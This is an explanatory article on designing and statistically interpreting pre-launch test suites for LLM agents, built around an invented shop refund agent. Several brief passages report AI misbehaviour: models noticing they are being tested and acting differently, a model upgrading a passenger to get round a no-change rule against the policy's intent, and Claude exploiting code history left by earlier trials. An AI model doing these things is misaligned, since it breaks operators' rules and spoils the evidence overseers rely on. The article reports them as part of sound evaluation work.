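# Realistic test cases for LLM agents without production traces

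## What an agent test case contains and what is unknown before launch

An agent consists of a large language model and the software that runs it. It works towards a goal over many steps by calling tools, which are functions such as looking up an order. The model requests a tool in the text it produces, and the software runs the tool and returns the result. Willison (2025) gives a short definition in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." Companies use agents to write software, do research and answer customers, and they want to know how an agent will behave before anyone depends on it.

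Teams test an agent on examples of the work it will do. The obvious source of these examples is production traces, the full records of real users working with the deployed agent, but a team that has not launched has none. It has to write its test cases, generate them, borrow them from elsewhere or gather them from a few early users.

For example, an online shop that opens in two months might want an agent to handle refunds in its chat window. The shop has a product catalogue, a refund policy and an order database that so far holds only invented records. No customer has written to the shop yet.

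### One complete test case

A test case, or task, consists of a starting situation, a request and a stated criterion of success. The case below is invented. Most of its policy is a cut-down version of the rules for an imaginary retailer in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents.

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Opening request | "Hi, my kettle leaks. I'd like my money back please." |
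| Facts the customer gives only when asked | Her name is Dana Reyes, postcode 30127. The kettle came last week, with a lamp she wants to keep. She would like the money on a new debit card but will accept the card she paid with. |
| Order database at the start | The date is 12 March. Order 1042: kettle €45, lamp €30, paid with the credit card ending 4471, delivered 5 March. Order 1077: a second kettle of the same model, €45, same card, still in transit. No refunds on either order. |
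| Refund policy | Confirm identity by email, or by name and postcode. Refund only delivered orders, within 30 days, and only once per order. Pay to the original payment method or an existing gift card. State the item, amount and destination, and get a clear yes, before changing any record. Pass anything else to a human. |
| Tools | Find a customer; read an order; issue a refund for given items to a given payment method; transfer to a human. |
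| Success | Order 1042 has the status "return requested" and one refund of €45, for the kettle, to card 4471. Every other record is as it was at the start. |

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduces 507 business tasks of this type and defines each case as five objects, x = (b₀, g, T, U, C). b₀ is the starting state of the database, g the user's goal, T the tools, U the rule by which a simulated user answers, and C a set of checks hidden from the agent. The agent can read the policy, but Dana has not said which order she means or where the money should go, so the agent has to ask or look it up.

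A trial is one attempt by the agent at one test case. In a good trial, the agent asks Dana for her name and postcode, finds her two orders, and sees that only one of the kettles has arrived. When she mentions the debit card, the agent explains that the policy rules it out, proposes the card ending 4471, waits for her to agree, and issues the refund. The trace of the trial contains all its messages, tool calls, tool results and outputs. The environment is whatever the agent reads and changes during the trial, in this case the order database and the four tools.

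Then a grader, which may be code, a model or a person, decides whether the trial succeeded. For Dana's case, a short program can compare the final database with the last row of the table. It checks the records because an agent's own account of its work is poor evidence. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight when there may be no reservation in the database. Li and colleagues define the verdict as a product of checks, V = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ, where each check is 0 or 1, so a single failed check fails the trial. An agent that correctly refunds the kettle but also refunds the lamp gets 0.

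Comparing databases can miss policy violations, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge. An agent that issues the refund without waiting for Dana's yes breaks the policy but leaves exactly the same records as one that waits, so the grader has to read the trace to catch it. Anthropic's example of a refund case therefore combines several graders. One checks that the database holds a processed refund, another that the agent verified the customer's identity and refunded no more than 100, and a third that it finished within ten turns. A second language model judges whether the agent explained the resolution clearly. The same guide advises against requiring an exact sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designer did not foresee.

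A test suite is a collection of such cases run together.

### Why agents are harder to test than single replies

If Dana had only asked how long she has to return a kettle, the test would need her question, the agent's reply and a rule that checks the reply for "30 days". Refunding the kettle takes perhaps eight steps, and a mistake in one affects the steps after it. If the agent opens order 1077 instead of 1042, it will find a kettle still in transit. It will then follow the policy correctly for that order and politely tell Dana that she must wait for the kettle to arrive.

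The agent's actions also change the environment in which it takes its next step. Yao and colleagues print the trace of a customer who wants to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat from one order, at a store that allows one exchange per order. The agent exchanged the keyboard as soon as the customer had chosen a replacement. That call changed the order's status from "delivered" to "exchange requested", so when the customer asked to exchange the thermostat, the tool rejected the request. Every message up to that point reads like decent service, but the agent should have asked whether there was anything else to exchange before it changed the order.

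Dana's second message depends on the agent's first reply. One agent will ask for her email address, while another will ask which kettle she means. A tester therefore cannot script her side in advance, and a person or program has to play her. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the usual method in recent tests of this type, a user simulator, which is a language model instructed to play the user in a conversation with the agent. The simulator can also introduce errors. For example, if it gives the order number in its first reply without being asked, the test becomes easier than the written case.

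Finally, the same case can pass once and fail the next time, because language models choose their words partly at random. Teams therefore run several trials per case, and they can summarize the results in two ways. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds, while pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced, is the chance that all k succeed. For a case that the agent passes 75% of the time, three trials give a pass@3 of about 98% and a pass^3 of about 42%. To estimate pass^k from n trials with c successes, Yao and colleagues compute C(c,k)/C(n,k) for each case and average it over the cases. This ratio is the share of possible groups of k trials in which every trial succeeded.

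The distinction matters because an average doesn't show whether the failures are concentrated in particular cases. A suite in which three-quarters of the cases always pass and the rest always fail has an average of 75%, and so does a suite in which every case passes three times out of four. Pass^3 is 75% for the first suite and 42% for the second. The shop knows which requests to send to a human only with the first suite.

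Repeated trials are only comparable if each starts from the same state. If Dana's refund from the first trial is still in the database, the second trial starts with her order already marked "return requested", and this leftover record makes the agent fail. Li and colleagues therefore reset the database before every attempt and share no records between attempts.

### What production traces would supply

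Six months after opening, the shop will have many traces, and it will learn several things from them that it can only guess at now.

One unknown is which requests will arrive. The staff expect complaints about broken kettles and late parcels, but they may not expect a man who wants a refund for his mother's order, or a customer who has already sent the kettle back without telling anyone.

Another unknown is how often each request arrives. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, define a program's operational profile as the specification of its inputs and their relative frequencies. Their procedure for system testing starts by selecting test cases in proportion to those frequencies, which they say may take special studies of existing systems to find. A shop replacing a human support desk with an agent can study that desk, but a shop that has not opened has no existing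 system to study.

Traces also preserve customers' wording. Staff who write test requests know the policy and tend to write requests it can answer, with one item, one problem and the order number. A customer following up on a phone complaint may write "still leaking!!" and attach nothing.

Traces also contain failures that nobody thought to look for, such as an agent promising the money by Friday when no tool gives it a date. Anthropic says that production monitoring catches problems that artificial tests miss, but that it lacks ground truth for grading. For example, a trace would record that the agent paid Dana €45, but somebody would still have to decide whether it should have.

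### Coverage, representativeness and behaviour under test

The shop would most like to know F, the agent's overall failure rate in real use. If we sort refund requests into kinds, then F = Σ wᵢfᵢ, where wᵢ is the share of real requests that belong to kind i and fᵢ is the agent's failure rate on that kind in real use. Before launch the shop knows none of these quantities, and a test suite can mislead it about each part of the sum.

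The suite may leave out some kinds of request altogether. Coverage is the share of the situations met in real use that the suite contains, and it can't be calculated before launch because nobody yet knows the full range of those situations. For agents in finance, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes a checklist of situations to include: routine and difficult tasks, requests at or beyond the edge of the agent's job, attempts to make it do something prohibited, tool failures, conflicting instructions, outdated data, and slow handovers to humans. It also calls for a coverage record of what the testers tried and what they left out. Such a record is worth keeping, though it can only list gaps that somebody was able to name.

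A test suite may also contain the right kinds of request in the wrong proportions. In a representative sample, each kind of request appears about as often as it does in real use. An unrepresentative one can change which agent scores higher. Suppose agent A succeeds on 95% of simple refunds and 50% of partial ones, while agent B succeeds on 85% and 80%. On a suite with equal numbers of each, B scores 82.5% and A scores 72.5%. But if nine in ten real customers want a simple refund and the rest want a partial one, A is the better agent, with a success rate of 90.5% against 84.5% for B.

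A test suite should not always match real frequencies, however. *Beyond Benchmark Islands* (2026) distinguishes how often a situation arises from how much a failure in it would cost, and argues that a suite should account for both. A suite that copied real frequencies might contain one fraud attempt or none, yet one successful fraud could cost the shop more than a hundred mishandled kettle cases. Including many rare, expensive cases is sensible as long as nobody treats the raw pass rate as a forecast. The shop can't weight the results back to real proportions because it has no known operational profile.

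Even if a suite contains every kind of request in the right proportion, it measures the agent's failure rates under test, which may differ from the fᵢ of real use. The test database is tidy, the tools respond at once and the simulated Dana never loses her temper. The model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and act differently. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) lists evaluation awareness, coverage and biased selection as the core difficulties with conventional pre-release tests.

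### What a score may be used to claim

If the refund agent passes 47 of 50 cases, whether that is a valid measurement depends on what the shop wants to conclude from it. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes the argument-based account of validity, in which validity belongs to the interpretation or use of a score and not to the test itself. The tester must therefore state the intended inference. Before launch, three inferences are likely, and their requirements differ considerably.

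The most modest conclusion a team can draw from a test set is that a change broke nothing. For example, the team rewords the agent's instructions, reruns the same fifty cases and looks for any that used to pass and now fail. Anthropic calls this a regression test and expects its pass rate to stay close to 100%. The proportions of different kinds of case hardly matter here, and the cases may be quite artificial, as long as they test the parts of the agent that the change could affect. A single new failure may be due to chance, which the team can check by running more trials. Behaviour outside the fifty cases remains untested.

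The shop may instead want to claim that one agent is better than another. If a quirk of the test, such as an overly patient simulator, makes the work easier for both agents to the same degree, the ranking still holds. It may not hold if one model is quicker to recognize that it is being tested, or if the agents have different strengths and the suite has the wrong mix of cases, as with A and B above. The shop also has to decide whether the ranking should apply only to the cases in the suite or also to similar cases. *New Report*, which the US standards agency NIST published in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a test's fixed questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly on the fixed questions even when the evidence is too weak to show a difference across the wider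 population.

The hardest claim to support is that failures in use will stay below some rate, say one refund in a hundred. The suite then needs good coverage, known proportions, enough cases to bound the rate, and an agent that behaves in the test as it would with customers. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) contrasts debug testing, which looks for defects to remove, with operational testing, which feeds the program the same distribution of inputs it will meet in use. Debug testing may well find more bugs, but of the two only operational testing gives a defensible estimate of how reliable the program is afterwards, and only if the test profile represents real use. OpenAI makes a related distinction for language models, treating a prediction of whether a bad behaviour will become more or less common as a lower standard than a prediction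 of how common it will be.

NIST's wider population doesn't solve the shop's problem, because it consists of questions similar to those already in the test. If two staff members wrote all fifty cases, a high score is evidence of how the agent handles the kind of request those two would write. The owner needs to know how it will handle customers' requests in order to decide whether it may pay refunds without a human approving each one.

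## Starting with twenty to fifty hand-written tasks

The refund agent has one test case so far, Dana's leaking kettle. In its January 2026 guide to agent evaluation, Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks rather than putting off testing, as many teams do because they think they need hundreds. Early in development, each change to an agent tends to have a large effect, which a small suite can detect. If the shop rewrites the agent's instructions and the agent goes from passing 12 of 30 cases to passing 24, the rewrite almost certainly helped. A move from 27 to 28 could easily be chance. Anthropic expects mature agents to need larger or harder suites.

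Anthropic's guide recommends that these first tasks be "drawn from real failures", which is difficult for an agent that has never had a user. The closest substitute in the guide is the list of things developers already check by hand before a release. At the shop, a developer might type "refund order 1042 please" after every change and look in the database. Staff can also play the customer. In *AI Evals* on hamel.dev, Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar advise teams that don't know how their product fails to use it extensively or recruit friends to use it. If a colleague asks for a refund and the agent refunds the wrong item, that is a real failure, even though the colleague isn't a real customer.

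The two sources disagree about writing tests before seeing any failures. Anthropic recommends it, to define what the agent should be able to do. Husain and Shankar generally advise against it, because nobody can anticipate what will break, and tell teams to write tests for "errors you discover, not errors you imagine". They make an exception for constraints where the team knows exactly what success looks like, such as never mentioning a competitor. Most of a refund policy is made up of such constraints. The shop already knows that a refund 31 days after delivery is wrong, so it can write that case today. It should probably wait for the staff's trials before writing tests for tone or length.

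### Checking the policy first

Anthropic points out that two engineers can read the same specification and interpret its edge cases differently. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) offers a way to find these ambiguities before anyone writes a test. Cao audited the airline and retail policies in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, by asking whether each clause covers the situation, whether it settles the edge cases, whether it combines clearly with the other clauses, and whether it depends on anything unwritten.

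The shop's policy is five lines long and has trouble with all four:

- It does not mention other losses, such as a carpet that the leaking kettle ruined.
- "Within 30 days" could run from the order or from delivery, and may or may not include day 30.
- "Only once per order" combines badly with partial refunds. If Dana gets her money for the kettle and the lamp fails a week later, she has used up her one refund. It is also unclear whether a request that breaks a rule gets a refusal or counts as "anything else" and goes to a human.
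- "An existing gift card" presumably means the customer's own.

Suppose the owner decides that the 30 days run from delivery and include the last day, and that gift cards must belong to the customer's account. The owner also decides that the agent should refuse whatever the policy forbids and explain why, and should pass to a human any request the policy does not mention and any second fault in the same order.

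Some of these gaps matter less if the tools close them. Cao found 15 gaps in the airline policy and two in the retail one, and the retail gaps affected no scores. For example, the retail policy doesn't specify whether a customer can cancel an order after changing it, but changing an order alters its status, and the tool then rejects a cancellation. Cao compared only two policies, which differ in complexity as well as in their tools, so it is still a hypothesis that the tools made the difference. Even so, a refund tool that rejects any order delivered more than 30 days ago would be an easy safeguard to add.

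### Eight cases for the refund agent

With the policy settled, the cases are quick to write. Each one below changes one or two details of Dana's situation. The first five come from policy clauses, the sixth from a tool failure, the seventh from foreseeable misuse, and the last from the limits of what the agent is supposed to handle.

| Case | Situation | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ordinary refund | Dana's kettle leaks, as before | One refund of €45 to card 4471 |
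| 2. Last day | The kettle arrived 30 days ago | One refund of €45 to card 4471 |
| 3. A day late | The kettle arrived 31 days ago | No refund; the agent has read the order and explained the limit |
| 4. No clear yes | Dana asks what she would get back, then says she will think about it | No refund; the agent has stated the item, amount and card |
| 5. Second fault | Dana had a refund for the kettle on 8 March, and now the lamp has failed | No second refund; transfer to a human |
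| 6. Tool failure | The refund tool records the refund but returns a timeout error | Exactly one refund of €45; the agent tells Dana it went through |
| 7. Impostor | Someone has Dana's name and order number but not her email address or postcode, and wants the money on a gift card | No refund; the agent reveals nothing about the order |
| 8. Outside the policy | Dana wants €200 for the ruined carpet | No refund; transfer to a human |

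More than half of these cases test whether the agent refrains from acting when it should. Anthropic recommends testing both where a behaviour should occur and where it should not, and learned this from web search in its own chat product. Its team wrote some queries that needed a search, such as the weather, and others that the model should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. A model that searches for everything would pass a suite with only the first kind, just as an agent that refunds everybody would pass a suite of only valid refund requests.

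An agent that does nothing can pass cases of restraint if the grader checks only the database. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2025) found that 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks were deliberately impossible, and that success on them meant leaving the database unchanged. An agent that returned empty responses therefore scored 38% on the airline tasks, ahead of an agent based on GPT-4o. In the table above, five of the eight cases end with the order database unchanged, so a silent agent would score 62.5% if the grader looked only at the database. To pass cases 3, 4, 5 and 8, the agent also has to do something that shows up in the trace. Case 7 needs a similar condition, for example that the agent asked for the postcode. The shop can check for this problem in a few minutes by running a do-nothing agent through the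 suite.

### Making each case fair

Anthropic considers a task good if two experts, working separately, would reach the same verdict on it. At the shop, the owner and the person who wrote the agent's instructions could each grade the same three or four traces. If Dana says "I suppose so" and only one of them counts it as a clear yes, the case needs another sentence saying whether that counts. The grader should also check only what the agent can learn from the task, its instructions or its tools. METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, found that several tasks in its own suite had instructions to reach a stated score but a grader that required agents to exceed it, so models that followed the instructions did worse than models that ignored them.

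Each case also needs a reference solution, a known correct result that passes every grader. For case 1, this could be a script that finds Dana, reads order 1042, states the refund, waits for her to agree and issues €45 to the right card. If the grader fails the script, the case is broken. Anthropic also suspects a broken task when a strong model fails it in all of many trials.

A reference solution shows that one correct answer passes, but other answers may also be correct. Zhu and colleagues recommend that graders accept every final state a successful agent could reach. If Dana had a gift card and didn't mind where the money went, a refund to either would be right.

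Leftovers from an earlier trial can raise a score as well as lower it. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an advantage by reading the history of code changes from earlier trials. Trials that share a limited resource, such as the server's memory, may also fail together, so ten such failures provide little more information than one.

The grader should judge the outcome, not the path, except for the few steps that the policy requires. Anthropic also suggests partial credit, since an agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund is better than one that fails immediately. Partial credit conflicts somewhat with the all-or-nothing verdict described earlier, but the shop can use both. It can report the share of trials that pass every check, because Dana either gets the right amount or doesn't, and keep the individual check results to see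 where the other trials went wrong.

Someone then has to read the traces. Anthropic does not take a score at face value until a person has done so. On hamel.dev, Husain and Shankar advise reading at least 30 traces before asking a model to suggest failures, because its guesses can bias the reader. In their example, which could have come from the shop, an agent passes refunds to a human, as the policy requires. The team might notice how frustrating this is for customers only after reading several conversations. Each of those trials would pass, but the owner might still want to change the policy.

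### How far a faulty suite can mislead

Professionally built suites contain many of these faults. On CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% and later 95%. Anthropic cites this case as a warning about grading bugs, vague tasks and restrictive software. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025), by the benchmark's maintainers, separates the causes. Replacing the software that ran the model, without changing the tasks, raised the score to 78%. Regrading eight tasks by hand and removing one whose dataset was no longer online raised it to 95%.

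So about two-thirds of the gain was unrelated to grading. The older Opus 4.1 scored almost ten points higher with the original software than with the new software, so the shop should test the model together with the exact software it will launch with. The grading errors had gone unnoticed partly because the best agents scored around 20% when the team built the benchmark. Better agents later found correct methods that the graders rejected, so a suite that looks sound with a weak agent may need another check after the shop switches to a stronger one.

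Anthropic's other example is harder to interpret. In a τ²-bench airline task, Opus 4.5 failed the test although, in Anthropic's words, it "came up with a better solution for the user". The policy forbade changes to basic economy flights, but it let those passengers move to a higher cabin, where flight changes were allowed. The model therefore upgraded the passenger first and then changed the flight. Anthropic acknowledges in the model's system card, a technical report on its testing, that such workarounds conflicted with the policy's apparent intent. They were probably not better for the airline. When Anthropic reworded the policy to rule out changing these flights by any route, the model stopped using the workarounds.

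Cao counts seven of the 50 airline tasks as having more than one defensible answer. GPT-5 passed 32% of its trials on those seven and 65% on the rest, while the two other models scored only about five points lower on the seven. Seven tasks with four trials each are weak evidence about any one model, but other audits also found many problems in this set. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps 26 of the original 50 tasks, after removing those that were ambiguous, had wrong answer keys, or had answers that contradict the policy. Repairing tasks one at a time can introduce new contradictions. In τ³-bench, the next version, the maintainers allowed the upgrade workaround in one task and refused it in another, although both depend on the same clause. The shop should correct the policy itself, so that the correction applies to every case.

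Faults like these distort pass rates, but their effect on rankings varies. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) reports defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents at the command line. In one task that the Terminal-Bench (2026) team repaired, the instructions asked for one database language and the tests expected another. After the repairs, scores rose by up to 12 points, but the order of 19 agents barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Anthropic's corrections to the airline tasks did change the ranking. Before them, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were tied at 70%, and Opus 4.1 had 63%. Afterwards, Opus 4.5 led with 88%, and Opus 4.1 was level with Sonnet 4.5 at about 78%.

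### Clear criteria and vague customers

The drawback of Anthropic's advice to write unambiguous tasks is that customers leave out information, and a suite of complete, careful requests never tests how the agent handles those omissions.

How fully a task is specified can change which agent looks best. For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote six vaguer versions of each of 48 fully specified tasks, then tested five models with four kinds of agent software in 20,160 runs. Average success was 76.5% on the full versions and 25.0% when the goal was ambiguous. The two models that did best with full information ranked fourth and fifth on the vague versions.

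When the researchers left out a rule that the agent was supposed to follow, success fell to 0%, even though agents finished the work in 77.5% of runs. The 0% is good evidence for Anthropic's position, because the graders enforced a rule that the agents had never seen, and agents that asked got no answer. A tester can fairly fault the agents only for seldom asking.

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) deleted one piece of information from tasks that Opus 4.5 could solve within three attempts. The model's success fell from 100% to 60.5%, and recovered to 73.7% when it could ask a simulated user questions. Vague wording was sometimes worse than omitting the information. Agents that read "the file" often made a confident wrong guess, while agents that saw no mention of a file were more likely to notice that something was missing.

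The solution is to write a vague request but give it an exact criterion for success. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) has 108 tasks written this way. In one, the user asks the agent to update candidates' records from their résumés without mentioning a format, but the existing records show which format to use, so a script can check the result.

Dana's case is similar, because the agent can look up or ask for everything she leaves out. By contrast, *SABER* (2025) reports τ-bench retail tasks in which the customer wants to pay with "the credit card" but has several on file. If neither the records nor the customer's script specifies which card, the agent has to guess and is graded on that guess.

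The shop can test each case by shortening its opening request and running several trials, much as Pu and colleagues did. If every trial still succeeds, the vagueness is harmless. If every trial fails, the agent needed the missing fact, and the case is fair only if the agent could have found that fact. If some trials succeed and others fail, that suggests the agent is guessing.

Some real requests still won't belong in the suite. A customer may never answer the agent's question, or may want something the owner and the staff disagree about. People can read and discuss the traces of such conversations, but a pass rate that included them would mean little. The staff are also still inventing the vagueness themselves, so it may not match how customers write.

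### Regression suites and capability suites

The cases the agent already handles form a regression suite. Those it still struggles with form a capability suite, which starts with a low pass rate. Once the agent passes a capability task reliably, Anthropic moves it into the regression suite. Husain and Shankar warn that a team passing 100% of its tests is probably not challenging its system enough, and that a 70% pass rate may be more meaningful. This is good advice for a capability suite, but on a regression suite a 70% pass rate would be a serious problem, because the agent would be failing tasks it used to handle.

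On a capability suite, pass@k measures whether the agent can do a task at all. If it handles case 6's timeout in 30% of trials, its pass@5 is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, so it can do the task. Its pass^5 is 0.3⁵, or 0.2%, which is far too low to move the case to the regression suite. The two measures can favour different agents. In AM-Bench's vague tasks, agents running on the Codex software succeeded at least once in three runs 36.1% of the time, against 28.1% for those on NullClaw. But NullClaw's agents succeeded in all three runs more often, 12.1% against 9.7%. A customer gets only one attempt, so the shop should care more about the second comparison.

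Random variation affects regression suites too. Suppose an unchanged agent passes each of 40 cases 98% of the time. It has about a 45% chance (0.98⁴⁰) of passing all 40 in one run. A team that blocked a release whenever a single case failed, without rerunning that case, would block more than half of its harmless changes.

A capability suite can support the claim that one version handles certain hard tasks better than another, as long as scores still have room to improve, whereas a regression suite supports only the claim that a change broke nothing the suite tests. The code-review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Opus 4.5 because Qodo's tests were single coding requests, which did not capture the model's gains on longer work.

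The owner can't use either suite to estimate how often the agent will mishandle a refund after launch. Even if the agent passed fifty tests in a row, it could still fail several percent of requests exactly like those in the tests. A language model can turn these eight cases into hundreds, but it would base them on the same policy and the same guesses about customers.

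## What fifty passed tests show about unseen use

Suppose the shop has expanded its suite to fifty cases, runs each once, and the refund agent passes them all. To work out what this implies about customers, start with two generous assumptions: each case is a random draw from the requests that customers will send, and the draws are independent. If the agent fails a share p of all requests, it passes n such cases in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

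(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For fifty cases the bound is 5.8%. An agent that mishandles one customer in seventeen would pass all fifty about one time in twenty. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/n when the number of cases, n, is large. This shortcut, known as the rule of three, gives 6% for fifty cases and 15% for twenty, slightly above the exact figures.

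| Cases passed, with no failures | Failure rate could still be as high as | Chance of missing a failure that affects 1% of requests |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 82% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 61% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 5% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | practically none |

So the shop needs 299 passes without a failure to support a claim of less than one failure in a hundred refunds, and 2,995 for one in a thousand. The last column is 0.99ⁿ. If the agent promises a refund by Friday in 1% of conversations, fifty representative cases will probably not reveal it.

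### Error bars when some cases fail

If the agent passes 45 of 50 cases, the textbook 95% confidence interval for its pass rate is 82% to 98%. The formula is p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed pass rate and n is the number of cases. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends intervals of this type for tests of language models. They rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve.

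Fifty results are too few for this. With 47 passes the interval runs past 100%, and with fifty passes its width is zero, as if the agent could never fail. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 sets of test results for which they knew the true success rate. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which calculates the margin of error from each candidate true rate instead of from the observed score. With z = 1.96, its ends are

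(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

For 45 passes in 50, this gives a pass rate between 79% and 96%. The agent may fail anywhere from 4 to 21 customers in 100, and the owner would probably make different decisions at the two ends of that range.

Comparing two agents on the same fifty cases is easier, because a hard case is usually hard for both. Say A passes 45 and B passes 41, with six cases that only A passes and two that only B passes. Both agents get the same result on the other 42, so those cases don't show which is better. If the agents were equally good, a split at least as uneven as six to two would still occur 29% of the time. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) gives a formula for the smallest true difference that a test would detect 80% of the time. For these results, that difference is 16 percentage points,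 so fifty cases are unlikely to show the shop which of two fairly similar agents is better.

The number of cases needed for a comparison also depends on the benchmark. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed finished benchmarks to find what share of the tasks was enough to reliably match the full run's verdict between two agents. It took 15% of the tasks on AppWorld (where agents operate simulated apps), 25% on τ-bench, and 90% on SWE-bench Verified (real software repairs). These figures apply only to reproducing a verdict on a fixed set of tasks, not to new tasks.

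All these intervals assume that the grader is right. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) warns against running statistical tests directly on a language-model judge's scores, even if the judge agrees well with people. The remedy is to have people grade some of the same traces and correct for the difference. Suppose a judge passes 180 of 200 traces, and staff grade a random 40 of them. If the judge passed 36 of those 40 and the staff passed 32, the judge's pass rate is ten points too high, and the estimate falls from 90% to 80%. The interval has to include the uncertainty in that correction. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 cases, or for fewer than 15 human labels when it makes this correction.

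### Repeated trials are not new cases

The shop could also get fifty results by running ten cases five times each. It would save writing forty cases, but the results would be worth less. If n tasks have m trials each, they carry about as much information as

nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent results. Here ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) contrasts this with variation within a task, which comes from the agent's own inconsistency. In a suite where three-quarters of the cases always pass and the rest always fail, ρ is 1, and repeating a case adds nothing. If every case has the same 75% chance of passing, ρ is 0, and another trial is as informative as a new case.

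*ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office agents in simulated workspaces, measured a ρ of 0.48 in a pilot. At that value, ten cases with five trials each are equivalent to 50/2.92, or about 17, independent results. Adding more trials per case can't raise that number above 10/0.48, or about 21. Even 17 is optimistic if every trial passes, because the shop then can't estimate ρ. The cautious choice is to count only the ten cases, which leaves a possible failure rate of up to 26%.

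Treating repeated attempts at the same task as independent makes error bars too narrow. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) ran 15 tasks five times each and found that intervals calculated over tasks were typically about 1.5 times as wide as intervals calculated over single attempts. The wider intervals came from a cluster bootstrap, which resampled whole tasks with replacement 10,000 times and kept each task's five attempts together. This method accounts for the repetition but works less well with few tasks, and the paper describes its intervals as approximate. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated clustered questions, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters achieved the right coverage at every sample size.

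Separate cases can also be clustered. All eight of the shop's hand-written cases are variations on Dana's order, so an agent that misreads order 1042 may fail several of them for the same reason. Repeated ratings from the same grader can be clustered as well. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of an item by the same model gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings on one benchmark. Repeated trials still show how consistently an agent handles a given case, which pass^k measures.

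If the agent fails five cases and the staff rewrite its instructions until all fifty pass, the rule of three no longer gives a valid 6% bound, because the staff have fitted the agent to those cases. The rewrite may also have broken something else. The bound requires fresh cases, run after the last change.

### Cases that nobody drew at random

The staff chose the shop's cases themselves, so the 5.8% bound strictly applies only to other cases they might have written the same way.

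A different mix of requests can reverse the ranking of two agents, and it also moves the score of a single unchanged one, as in this invented example with three kinds of refund request:

| Kind of request | Failure rate | Share of suite | Share in an ordinary month | Share in January |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole order | 2% | 40% | 80% | 40% |
| Part of an order | 10% | 30% | 15% | 10% |
| Made after the 30 days | 40% | 30% | 5% | 50% |
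| **Overall pass rate** | | **84.2%** | **94.9%** | **78.2%** |

The suite overstates the agent's failure rate for an ordinary month and understates it for January, when people return presents bought in November. Without knowing the real share of each kind of request, the shop can conclude only that the overall failure rate lies between the rates for the easiest and hardest kinds, here 2% and 40%. The rates for each kind are also uncertain. A suite of fifty tests with this mix has 15 late requests, and even if all 15 passed, the failure rate for late requests could still be as high as 18%.

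Wohlin, a software engineer at Lund, described the same problem for conventional programs. A reliability figure certified under one pattern of use may not hold if users change their habits or the program gains new functions. Wohlin proposed a way to update the figure without repeating all the tests, but the method relies on measurements from earlier testing under a known pattern of use.

A missing kind of request does more damage than a wrong proportion. Give the kinds that the suite omits a combined weight w₀ and a failure rate f₀. The weighted sum for the real failure rate then becomes

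F = w₀f₀ + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ.

The test doesn't measure f₀, which could be anything from 0 to 1, so F could be anywhere from the sum of the tested terms to that sum plus w₀. Suppose one customer in ten has already sent the item back without telling anyone, and no test case covers this. An agent that is perfect on everything else could fail anywhere from 0 to 10% of its customers. Ten thousand more passes on the tested kinds would not narrow that range, and the shop doesn't know w₀ either.

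A random sample of real conversations avoids the problem, because every kind of request will eventually appear in it as the sample grows. For developers who have such a sample, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) treats coverage as mainly a matter of sample size and noticing the failures.

### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

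Software engineers faced these problems long before language models. According to *The Operational Profile* (Musa, 1996), Musa and his colleagues introduced the profile in 1987 to make testing and the resulting reliability figures as realistic as possible. In an example from Musa and Ackerman, a program failed 98 times in 11 hours of processor time while engineers fixed its faults. Using the lengthening gaps between failures, a statistical model estimated with 95% confidence that the program now failed at most about 1.5 times an hour. It also predicted that the program would reach its target of one failure in twenty hours after at most ten more hours of testing.

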